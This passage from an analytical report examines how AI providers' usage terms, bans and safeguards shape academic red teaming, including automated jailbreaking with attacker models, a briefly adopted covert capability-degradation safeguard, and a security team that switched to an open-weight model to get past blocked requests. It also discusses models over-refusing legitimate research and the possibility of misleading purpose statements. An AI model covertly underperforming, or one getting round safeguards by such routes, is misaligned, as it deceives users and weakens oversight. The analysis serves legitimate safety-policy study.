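Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals.

The 11% success rate for appeals is not a reliable estimate of how many bans were mistaken. Appeals amounted to only 3.5% of bans, and the people who appealed were probably more likely than the rest to have a good case. Overturned bans came to about 0.4% of all bans, but that is no better an estimate, because many wrongly banned people may not have appealed. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

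Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, or about 4% of appeals, for July to December 2024. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and the latest total is nearly eight times that. Part of the rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. It described its 2024 figures as bans for breaking the usage policy, while its 2026 description also covers breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and use from unsupported regions. The share of successful appeals has also risen, which could mean that Anthropic makes more mistakes or that it has become more willing to correct them.

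None of these totals separates research accounts from other accounts, or API customers from chatbot users. They also don't separate jailbreaking from spam or from logins in unsupported countries. A research group therefore can't use them to work out its risk of a ban or its chance of winning an appeal.

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, has no comparable total. For the same six months, it gives counts of government requests for user data and of child safety reports, and links to separate reports required by EU law. Those reports sort enforcement actions by type of violation, but their figures aren't comparable either. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they cover only the EU, count some warnings as suspensions, and may record several actions against a single piece of content. The services they cover include ChatGPT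 and the Sora video generator but not the API, where a group would normally run an attacker model. Google does not appear to publish a comparable total for Gemini accounts.

### Cases that touch red teamers

There are no statistics on researchers, so the evidence consists of individual cases, few of them well documented. The best known is OpenAI's 2025 ban of Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks of newly released models under that pseudonym. Pliny attacks the providers' own products, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a university group that uses a GPT model to write attacks on a downloaded model.

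OpenAI has also acknowledged suspending people by mistake. On June 5, 2026, its status page reported a problem with account access, and later that it had restored "incorrectly suspended users". Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the notice, lists the duration as 2 hours and 42 minutes. The notice doesn't mention researchers or explain what caused the suspensions.

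Complaints from users are weaker evidence. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user claimed to hold the company's certification for cybersecurity work and to have lost their account without warning. A staff member replied that a team was investigating the reported bans. The reply confirms that several people complained, but it doesn't establish whether the user was certified, what the account had been doing, or whether a safeguard caused the ban. The user also suggested unusually high usage as a possible reason.

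None of these cases involves an academic group that lost an account for using a closed model as its attacker. Such bans may be rare, or groups may keep quiet about them, especially if they broke the terms. Groups that avoided closed attackers from the start would not appear in the record.

### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The measures described so far all give the user some sign, such as an error, a code, a notice or an email. In June 2026 Anthropic briefly adopted a measure that gave users no such sign.

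When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it stated in the system card that it would limit Fable's help with "frontier LLM development", such as building systems for the first, largest stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip designs. Fable passed cybersecurity and biology requests to another model, but it would answer these requests itself, less effectively and without the user knowing. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which named the methods as changing the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and a light form of additional training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

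Researchers objected within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling the plan "appalling" and reported critics' fears that the secrecy in particular would hold back academic research. Anthropic had backed down by June 10, according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

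*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. The argument about probing applies directly to red teaming, because an attacker can learn which attempts got through from the same signal that lets an honest researcher interpret a result.

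Anthropic kept the restriction, but under the revised version in its *System Card* (2026), these requests get the same visible switch or refusal as requests about cybersecurity and biology. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic has since added similar classifiers to Opus 5.5, also with visible switching.

With its hidden safeguard, Anthropic showed that a provider can selectively weaken a model's answers without telling users, and that it was prepared to do so. The safeguard was not aimed at jailbreak research, and a group sending 4,000 requests for attack prompts would probably never have triggered it.

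### Why hidden degradation would corrupt a measurement

Suppose a provider silently weakened an attacker model on some requests. Let *p* be the chance that a normal attempt succeeds, *q* the lower chance for a weakened one, and *d* the share of attempts affected. The group would measure an attack success rate of

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{observed}} = (1-d)\,p + d\,q$$

and would have no way of separating the two terms. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt succeeded at least once on about 128 of 200 behaviors in 20 tries each. If the provider weakened half of the attempts at each behavior, cutting their chance to 1%, the measured rate would fall to 3%. The attacker would succeed at least once on only about 92 behaviors. The target would look considerably safer although nothing about it had changed. *AMT-X* gave the same warning about filters that suppress an attacker's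 writing, but filters at least tend to leave gaps that a researcher can find.

Running more attempts would not correct this bias, because a larger sample reduces only random error. Comparisons between attacker models would also be less reliable, since a closed model weakened on half its requests could lose to an inferior open-weight one.

If a provider silently weakened the judge, the measured success rate could be too low or too high, depending on whether the judge missed real successes or accepted false ones. If the provider secretly weakens the target's harmful answers, real attackers get the weakened answers too, so a lower success rate would be correct. But a judge may mark a detailed, confident answer as a success without noticing that the information is useless, and the measured rate would then overstate the danger.

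A visible block causes less trouble because the group can count it. On Agents' Last Exam, evaluators of Fable 5 reported the tasks it completed alone separately from those in which Opus took part. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus's substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second. Readers can tell what each score means. Blocked attempts are unlikely to be a random sample, so a group that drops them would be left with its milder test behaviors, but it would know this and could report it.

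How easily evaluators can spot a model switch also depends on where the provider puts the notice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus as a separate event in the log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find which model had done the work.

A group can partly guard against hidden changes to the attacker model by using it to attack the same unchanged open-weight model, with the same prompts, before and after each experiment. If the attacker's success rate on that model drops by more than chance would explain, something about the attacker has changed. The test can't distinguish deliberate weakening from a routine update, and it would miss a safeguard that reacts only to the subjects in the main experiment.

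## Three views of what the rules do to research

A group that downloads its attacker model does not risk account bans, blocked requests or hidden changes to the model. Some argue that providers' rules discourage independent testing and push it toward open-weight models. Others would choose an open-weight attacker regardless of the rules. Providers and some researchers argue that companies have to restrict attack writing and should make exceptions only for people they have vetted. Most of the published arguments are about testing closed models or using them in research generally, so applying those arguments to attacker models is an inference.

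### The rules discourage independent testing

Longpre and 22 co-authors made the main case for this view in March 2024. They specialized in red teaming, privacy, security and law, and said the rules had affected their own work. They accepted that companies write their terms to deter malicious users. But the same terms prohibit good-faith attempts to find flaws, and let a company close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Researchers usually need that account for other projects too, so closing it would disrupt much more than one experiment.

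Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection AI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They described one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning after the artist reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in its images. Suspensions without refunds could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

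On this view, the rules do most of their damage before any company suspends anyone. Researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, then limit their own work accordingly. Some choose milder subjects. Others share their findings only with close contacts, so the public learns about flaws late and other groups can't check the work. Because malicious users ignore the terms, the rules mostly stop people who would have reported what they found.

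These observations came from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues called the sample imperfect, partly because it left out researchers the rules had already deterred. Someone who holds this view would therefore say the true effect is larger. Longpre and colleagues also saw a precedent in social media, citing a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit.

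Longpre and colleagues also described something close to displacement. Most of the research they knew of used either OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. They attributed Llama's popularity to its downloadable weights, which let researchers red team on their own machines without risking an account. They were writing about target models, but the reasoning applies at least as well to attacker models, which are easier to replace.

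The comparison by Longpre and colleagues is now a historical record, covering OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere at the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their policies, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies promised not to sue people who reported flaws, but these promises mostly covered conventional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith.

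Anthropic now accepts appeals, so that part of the comparison is out of date. A supporter of this view would answer that the terms have become stricter. OpenAI dropped its research exception in 2025, and Anthropic now forbids users from bypassing other companies' guardrails.

Longpre and colleagues considered the companies' researcher access programs an inadequate substitute for independent access because the programs had too little money and too narrow a range of participants, and each company chose who would examine its own product. Applicants without connections might never hear back, and many people had the impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped. Researchers could wait for a reply, or break the policy and risk losing their accounts. They therefore asked companies to adopt safe harbors, which are promises not to sue or suspend people for good-faith research.

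### Researchers would choose open-weight attackers anyway

Researchers in several fields have given reasons unrelated to bans on jailbreaking for preferring downloaded models. If they are right, most red-teaming groups would keep using their current attacker models even after a provider lifted its restrictions.

One reason is that other people need to be able to repeat the experiment. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes a "versioning problem" with closed models, whose makers change them and eventually retire them. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the work done on them. A provider could reduce the problem by letting users pick an exact version and committing to keep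 it available, but the paper's co-authors knew of none that did.

How much this matters depends on what the group wants to show. According to the same paper, closed models are acceptable for proving that something is possible and for producing candidate solutions that people can check. Anyone with access to the target can check a jailbreak by trying the saved text, so a closed attacker is good enough for a group that only wants to show that the target has a weakness. But an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the target, so another laboratory needs the same attacker to get a comparable number. For comparisons between models, closed models are sufficient "only in principle", according to the paper.

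A downloaded model stays the same as long as the group keeps its copy, but hardware and software can change the results, so the paper also advises researchers to record both. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for computational linguistics, gives some institutional support for leaving closed models out by telling reviewers not to demand them as points of comparison.

Researchers can also retrain a downloaded model. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), earlier studies typically used attackers with little safety training, because models with more of it usually refuse to take part. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran uncensored open-weight attackers locally so that refusals would not distort the results. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* lists open-source training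 software and five downloadable models, four of them under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. A written exemption from a provider's terms would not have given any of these teams a model they could alter themselves.

Some people add that open-weight models make more realistic attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that red teams can imitate adversaries better when they use the same public tools. A jailbreak that could only be written with a specially approved version of a closed model might be weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do.

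Running a model locally also removes the charge for each request. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run their own models, one member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens had cost $20 in electricity, excluding the price of the hardware, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. At those rates, the 12,000 calls in the earlier example would cost about $1.20 through the API if each used 2,000 tokens, so a small study would save little. The saving matters more for groups that run millions of requests or would otherwise use an expensive frontier model.

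The remaining reason is confidentiality. *Can AI interview?* (2026) explains that its research team built an interviewing system that can run on local models partly because an API would send participants' personal stories to an outside company. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) also recommends local models partly because they keep sensitive prompts and detection strategies away from third parties.

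For red teamers, the sensitive material is a working jailbreak that nobody has fixed yet. When a closed model writes one, the model's maker receives the text immediately, possibly before the target's maker knows about the flaw. Anthropic has required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which it says lets it study and counter jailbreaks. A group that used Fable 5 to attack another company's model would therefore leave its unpublished findings with a competitor of that company for a month.

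### Companies have to restrict attack writing

Supporters of restrictions argue that providers have trouble telling testers from criminals. Both can send the same request for a jailbreak, and the result works for whoever has it. Explaining the purpose doesn't help much, because a criminal can copy the explanation. If a provider allowed attack writing for everyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals could get access too.

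Anthropic has made this argument about cybersecurity. It says the question that separates legitimate from harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It lists penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties among the high-risk activities that it expects Fable 5 to block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". The policy is about attacks on computer systems, but the reasoning applies easily to jailbreaks. Even Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard for developers to distinguish researchers from malicious users without a notable burden, though they thought companies could solve the problem.

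On this view, the provider should check who is asking, because it can't decide from the request alone. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) connects this approach with "structured access", an idea associated with the researcher Toby Shevlane. Under structured access, developers offer dangerous capabilities only through an interface they control, where they can monitor, log and restrict use. A provider could approve a university group, loosen the safeguards on its account, monitor its use and withdraw permission if something goes wrong.

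The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives supporters some evidence that control works. It warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models. It also says that such flaws are harder to find with closed models alone, because providers can control and monitor those models.

Criminals can download attacker models too, but supporters of the rules can reply that the best closed models are usually more capable than anything a person can run at home. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* attributes this difference to the hardware that large models need. Supporters can add that a provider has no duty to supply a better tool just because a worse one is available. The paper also recognizes that a company controlling access can abuse its position, which open release prevents.

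### What one jailbreak report cost Anthropic

Providers also have commercial reasons to care who produces jailbreaks. In June 2026, a report by outside researchers led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a few partners could use. By then, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

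Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared the findings with administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

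At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the two models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer that evening. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

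The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the directive. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It argued that recalling models over findings like this one would essentially stop all new releases by every leading company. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

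The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Outside researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable through a channel Anthropic opened on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

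Amazon's researchers were testing Fable itself, not using one model to attack another, but the case still supports the argument for vetted access. If all of a product's customers can lose access to it because of a single report about a jailbreak that the company considers minor, a provider has good reason to want to know who is generating thousands of jailbreaks and what they will do with them. A provider whose model writes the attack on a competitor's system could also be drawn into the competitor's crisis.

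Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. She had created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. Anthropic gave her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Anthropic was not paying her.

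In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris called the directive "misguided". She argued that the report showed Fable doing ordinary defensive work on software, that nobody could remove that ability without making the model worse at defense, and that export controls would not reach foreign and open-weight models. She had earlier helped renegotiate a similar rule, a 2013 international agreement on "intrusion software" that accidentally covered the information sharing defenders rely on. Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* that 54 security professionals signed an open letter two days after the directive, asking the government to lift the controls.

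After Fable came back, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new classifier was sending routine defensive work to a weaker model while attackers kept using other systems. She doubted that vetting would solve this problem, because most organizations that need help would never qualify for Mythos. She expected other American companies to adopt oversensitive safeguards too, for fear of getting the same treatment.

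People who think the rules discourage testing could also cite the episode. A company that has lost its main product over an outside report may become less welcoming to outsiders who look for flaws. Nolan reported a related warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government.

### Where the views conflict

A person could consistently believe that the rules deter some researchers, that others prefer open-weight models anyway, and that providers still need some restrictions. The disagreement is about how much each of these matters, and it depends on four disputed points.

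- What causes the choice of attacker? If the rules do, researchers should mention them when they explain their choice, and open-weight attackers should have become more common as the terms became stricter. If researchers choose them for repeatability and control, the habit should be older than the bans.
- How much does a group lose by using an open-weight attacker? If the loss is small, displacement does little harm to research, but then the restrictions don't deprive criminals of much either. A large loss would strengthen both the complaint about the rules and the case for having them.
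- Do the existing access programs fit this work? Vetted access is only a real exception if some program lets a university group use a closed model to write thousands of jailbreaks, including jailbreaks for other companies' models.
- Would safe harbors do better? They would protect anyone who follows published rules, without requiring a company to choose its testers in advance. But a company would still have to tell a researcher from someone pretending to be one, perhaps only after the jailbreaks exist.

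## Whether the rules explain the choice of open attackers

Provider rules displaced a research group from closed attackers only if the group would have chosen one under looser rules. A count of papers with open-weight attackers can't establish displacement, because it would include groups that wanted to retrain their attacker and never considered a closed one.

Seven causes could lead a group to use an open-weight attacker, and two hypothetical offers from a provider help to tell them apart. In the first, the provider gives the group written permission to write jailbreaks with its model and promises not to suspend the account, but leaves the model and its filters unchanged. In the second, the provider keeps its terms and penalties but offers a model that writes jailbreaks without refusals or blocks.

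| Reason for using an open-weight attacker | Would permission change the choice? | Would a closed model that complies change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Yes | No |
| Fear of suspension | Yes, if the group trusts the promise | No |
| Trained refusal | No | Yes |
| Real-time safeguards | No | Yes |
| Cost | No | No |
| Reproducibility | No | No |
| Need for weights | No | No |

Of the reasons a group might choose an open attacker, only contract terms and fear of suspension come from the provider's rules. A group can have several reasons at once. For example, if a closed model refuses a group's requests, the group may download an open model because it can retrain that model to comply.

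### The reasons researchers give

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated jailbreaking from George Mason University and Amazon, gives the fullest explanation for choosing an open attacker. The researchers used three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3. Of the models they tried, only that family consistently complied with requests to write attacks for all 100 harmful goals in a standard test set. Most of the others refused, even when the researchers explicitly described the task as red teaming. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B produced a usable attack for only 16%, 21% and 17% of the goals against three targets, and those attacks were typically weak.

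Llama-3.3-70B is also an open-weight model. Its refusals come from its training, so the obstacle Rahman and colleagues documented exists outside closed services too.

Fear of OpenAI's terms is also unlikely to explain their choice. One of their nine targets was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so those terms applied whichever attacker they used. A group worried about the terms would more likely have left GPT-5.5 out, unless it had permission to test it.

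Rahman and colleagues considered retraining a model to remove its refusals, which earlier work had done with a small number of examples. They decided against it because they lacked time and thought such work belongs in controlled settings with restricted access. They called the shortage of compliant attacker models the most significant limit on how far their results generalize. They think reproducible red teaming now depends on "the incidental availability of a compliant model", and that researchers need controlled infrastructure for probing frontier systems.

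Dheekonda's team and Franco, both described earlier, also gave refusals as their reason.

Other groups needed weights because their methods involve training the attacker. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a judge model's verdicts, to prepare the attacker for goals it had not seen in training. *Siren* (2025) published some of its trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves, and asked people to email for the more sensitive ones. An adapter is useful only to someone who also has the underlying model's weights. The paper's ethics statement covers the release of code, data and adapters but doesn't mention any provider's terms.

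*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) combines both reasons. Its researchers trained one model to play attacker and defender and measured how often it refused the attacker role. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25.27% of the time, while three sizes of Qwen all refused less than 0.11% of the time. When the researchers started from a version of Llama altered to suppress refusals, the rate fell to 7.21%. They attributed Llama's refusals to its known tendency to refuse too much.

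Open-weight models can differ in refusal rate by a factor of more than 200. Some of the apparent preference for open-weight attackers may be a preference for Qwen.

### Researchers who used closed attackers

Other groups have used closed attackers while the providers' restrictions were in force. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested two closed attackers (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 3 Mini) and two open-weight ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B). Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets for each of 70 harmful requests. The two closed attackers alone would have written about 12,600 messages (2 × 9 × 70 × 10), roughly three times as many as in the example of 4,000 requests.

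The targets included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, so part of the experiment was variant (a), in which the attacker and target share a maker. Google's policy at the time already prohibited this, with a possible exception for scientific work. In describing their method, Hagendorff and colleagues explained why they wanted reasoning models but not why they chose these four, and they didn't discuss permission. They may have had permission, relied on the exception, or thought the terms didn't apply. The providers' monitoring did not stop the experiment, and *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026.

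The two closed attackers were also more cooperative than one might expect. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail after its target had started to produce harmful content. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognized that it had succeeded and withdrew, citing ethical or safety constraints. Qwen3 235B sometimes misunderstood its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak, though Rahman and colleagues found Qwen-3 the only willing family, so a family's behavior can differ between setups. A group could therefore be wrong to assume that closed models will refuse and that open-weight models won't.

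In *Claudini* (2026), researchers from institutions including Imperial College London and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems had AI agents write and improve software that searches for attacks on open-weight models. They ran most of the experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 and compared it with GPT-5.5 and two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. They said they wanted to test frontier agents. Their discussion of the work's impact covers malicious use but not Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms.

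OpenAI had removed its research exception by the time this group used GPT-5.5, so the change evidently didn't deter everyone. But the case isn't strong evidence that researchers ignore clear bans, because the target models were open-weight, as in variant (c), where OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms are unclear and probably allow the work. The agents were also writing software rather than jailbreak prompts, and models may refuse that less often.

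*AgentRedBench* is another recent paper with a closed attacker, Claude Haiku, which was also the judge. For *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's own staff compared the company's specially trained attacker with an ordinary GPT-5.5 on ten test scenarios in which an agent might leak data. Both used the same red-teaming software, and each started from scratch three times. OpenAI doesn't need its own permission, and its staff may work with different safeguards from its customers. Still, the comparison shows that a general-purpose closed model can serve as an attacker when its maker allows it.

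The comparison below covers the eight outside studies whose choice of attacker is clearest. It gives the researchers' own reason where they stated one, and otherwise what their method required.

| Study | Attacker models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen-3, three sizes | Most other models refused |
| Dheekonda's team | Kimi 2.5 | Other models refused |
| Franco | Uncensored open-weight models | To keep refusals from distorting results |
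| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* | A model the team trained | Method trains the attacker |
| *Siren* | Models the team trained | Method trains the attacker |
| *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* | Llama and Qwen models the team trained | Method trains the attacker |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | Two closed, two open-weight | Wanted reasoning models |
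| *Claudini* | Two closed, two open-weight | Wanted frontier agents |

Of the six studies that used only open-weight attackers, three point to refusals as the reason and three to the need to train the attacker. The available evidence suggests that permission from providers alone would probably not have changed any of these choices, but the three groups that met refusals might have used a closed model if it had complied.

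Eight studies are too few to represent the field, and researchers are more likely to report some reasons than others. They can report a model's refusal as a technical fact in the methods section, but few would write that they feared a lawyer's letter or an account ban, and those who broke a provider's terms have good reason not to mention them. Suppose half of all groups with open-weight attackers chose them out of fear, and one in ten of those groups would say so in print. Then each paper has a 5% chance of mentioning it, and the chance that none of six papers does is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The lack of any mention is therefore likely whether or not the terms influenced the choice of attacker.

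The published record also leaves out groups that abandoned their projects after reading a usage policy, and Longpre and colleagues saw the same gap in their informal sample. The studies with closed attackers show that the terms don't deter everyone, but not how many groups the terms did deter.

### What counts as a refusal

When researchers do blame refusals, they may be describing something else. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) studied AI models doing penetration testing (simulated break-ins to find weaknesses in a computer system). Its software recorded a run as "refused" if the model declined or the provider's filter stopped the response. With Anthropic's models, it also recorded almost any error other than a rate limit as "refused", including the error that means the servers are overloaded.

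A refusal rate calculated this way would combine trained refusals, blocks by real-time safeguards and errors from busy servers. Researchers using Anthropic's models can now separate some of these with the codes that accompany a blocked request. When a group runs Llama-3.3-70B on its own machine, there is no provider's filter, so the refusals Rahman and colleagues reported are easier to interpret than a complaint about a closed model.

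### When an explanation makes matters worse

A researcher whose requests are refused would probably try explaining their purpose. The online post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes an informal experiment from November 2025, which suggests that this can lead to more refusals. The task was to rewrite a harmful request and its context as a safe paraphrase of the same length and technical level, in order to build a harmless counterpart to part of HarmBench.

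The author gave the same 100 items to four models, in three runs with fixed settings, and compared how often they refused. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave degraded or partial answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning on, completed the task.

If the effect is real and common, it puts honest researchers at a disadvantage. A group that states its purpose would get fewer usable answers than one that doesn't, and would have a reason to try misleading descriptions instead. Rahman and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since describing the task as red teaming didn't get most of their models to comply. But they didn't report results without the description, so it's unclear whether it helped, hurt or made no difference.

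The experiment is weak evidence about attacker models, though. The author called it quick. The models have all since been superseded, and of the two Claude models, the newer one did the task. All three runs used the same 100 items, so an unusual set of items would affect every run. The experiment also tested only one phrase, so it can't show whether models react to safety research in particular or to any stated purpose. Most importantly, the task was to make harmful text harmless. A model asked for an actual jailbreak might refuse regardless of the explanation, or might help only if given one.

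The author drew a broader conclusion than the data support. They suspected that laboratories do their own safety research with less restricted versions of their models, and argued that the public versions are less useful for this work by default. OpenAI's use of GPT-5.5 as an attacker is consistent with that suspicion, but it doesn't show whether its staff had a less restricted version.

### What the largest review recorded

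*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) is a systematic review of red-teaming papers. Wan and colleagues searched the proceedings of major conferences on language, human-computer interaction and AI, found 433 papers, and kept 76 that red team text-based models or agents. For each paper they recorded the dataset, the list of risks, the definition of harm, the method of judging success and the metrics. The review might have shown whether the rules explain the choice of open attackers if they had also recorded each paper's attacker and the reason for choosing it.

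Wan and colleagues did not record the attacker model or the reason for choosing it, because they were studying how researchers decide what counts as harm. They ran their search in June 2025, before OpenAI removed its research exception, so even if they had recorded the attacker models, the 76 papers could describe only the earlier period. They also warned that their corpus may miss preprints, industry reports and jailbreak studies that don't use the term "red teaming", so a count of attackers in it would not describe the whole field.

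One of the review's findings does bear on whether the rules deter researchers. Some papers took their categories of harm from the usage policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as Mazeika and colleagues did for HarmBench, so at least some red teamers have opened these policies. They may have read only the list of forbidden content and skipped the clauses on circumventing safeguards, but it would be hard to argue that the whole field is unaware of the policies.

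### The closest documented case

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a cybersecurity report, gives the clearest account of researchers leaving closed models for an open-weight one. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems, and the company wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions the agent had taken.

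The security team first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. So the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally take. Hugging Face noted that this also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its systems.

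The order of events makes this better evidence than any of the red-teaming papers. The team tried closed models first, ran into a barrier and then switched. The advantage of keeping data in-house came up only afterward. If the team had started with GLM-5.2 and later mentioned both confidentiality and safeguards, nobody could tell which reason had mattered.

Even here, the kind of barrier is slightly unclear. Hugging Face's account refers to providers' guardrails blocking requests, which sounds like a real-time safeguard. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable and reports that they "largely refused", which could mean either that a classifier blocked the requests or that the models were trained to refuse them.

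Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also mentioned penalties, saying in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that a company in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refusing to look at malicious code "or getting your account flagged". He didn't say that Hugging Face's account had been flagged. His company depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in them. In its more restrained written disclosure, Hugging Face said that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

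Several differences limit what the case can reveal about attacker models.

- The barrier was a safeguard. No contract term forbade Hugging Face from investigating a break-in to its own systems, so written permission would not have helped unless the provider also adjusted its filters.
- The task was reading attack material, not writing jailbreaks. Since Anthropic's classifiers target cybersecurity but not jailbreak writing by name, a group writing jailbreaks probably meets fewer automatic blocks than Hugging Face did, but stricter contract terms.
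- The team had an intruder in its systems and couldn't wait for an approval or an appeal. A university group usually can.

The resemblance is strongest for judge models, which have to read whatever dangerous text the target produced, much as Hugging Face's models had to read the intruder's commands. Real-time safeguards might therefore lead a group to move its judge to an open-weight model, even if its closed attacker works well.

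### Other security researchers who switched

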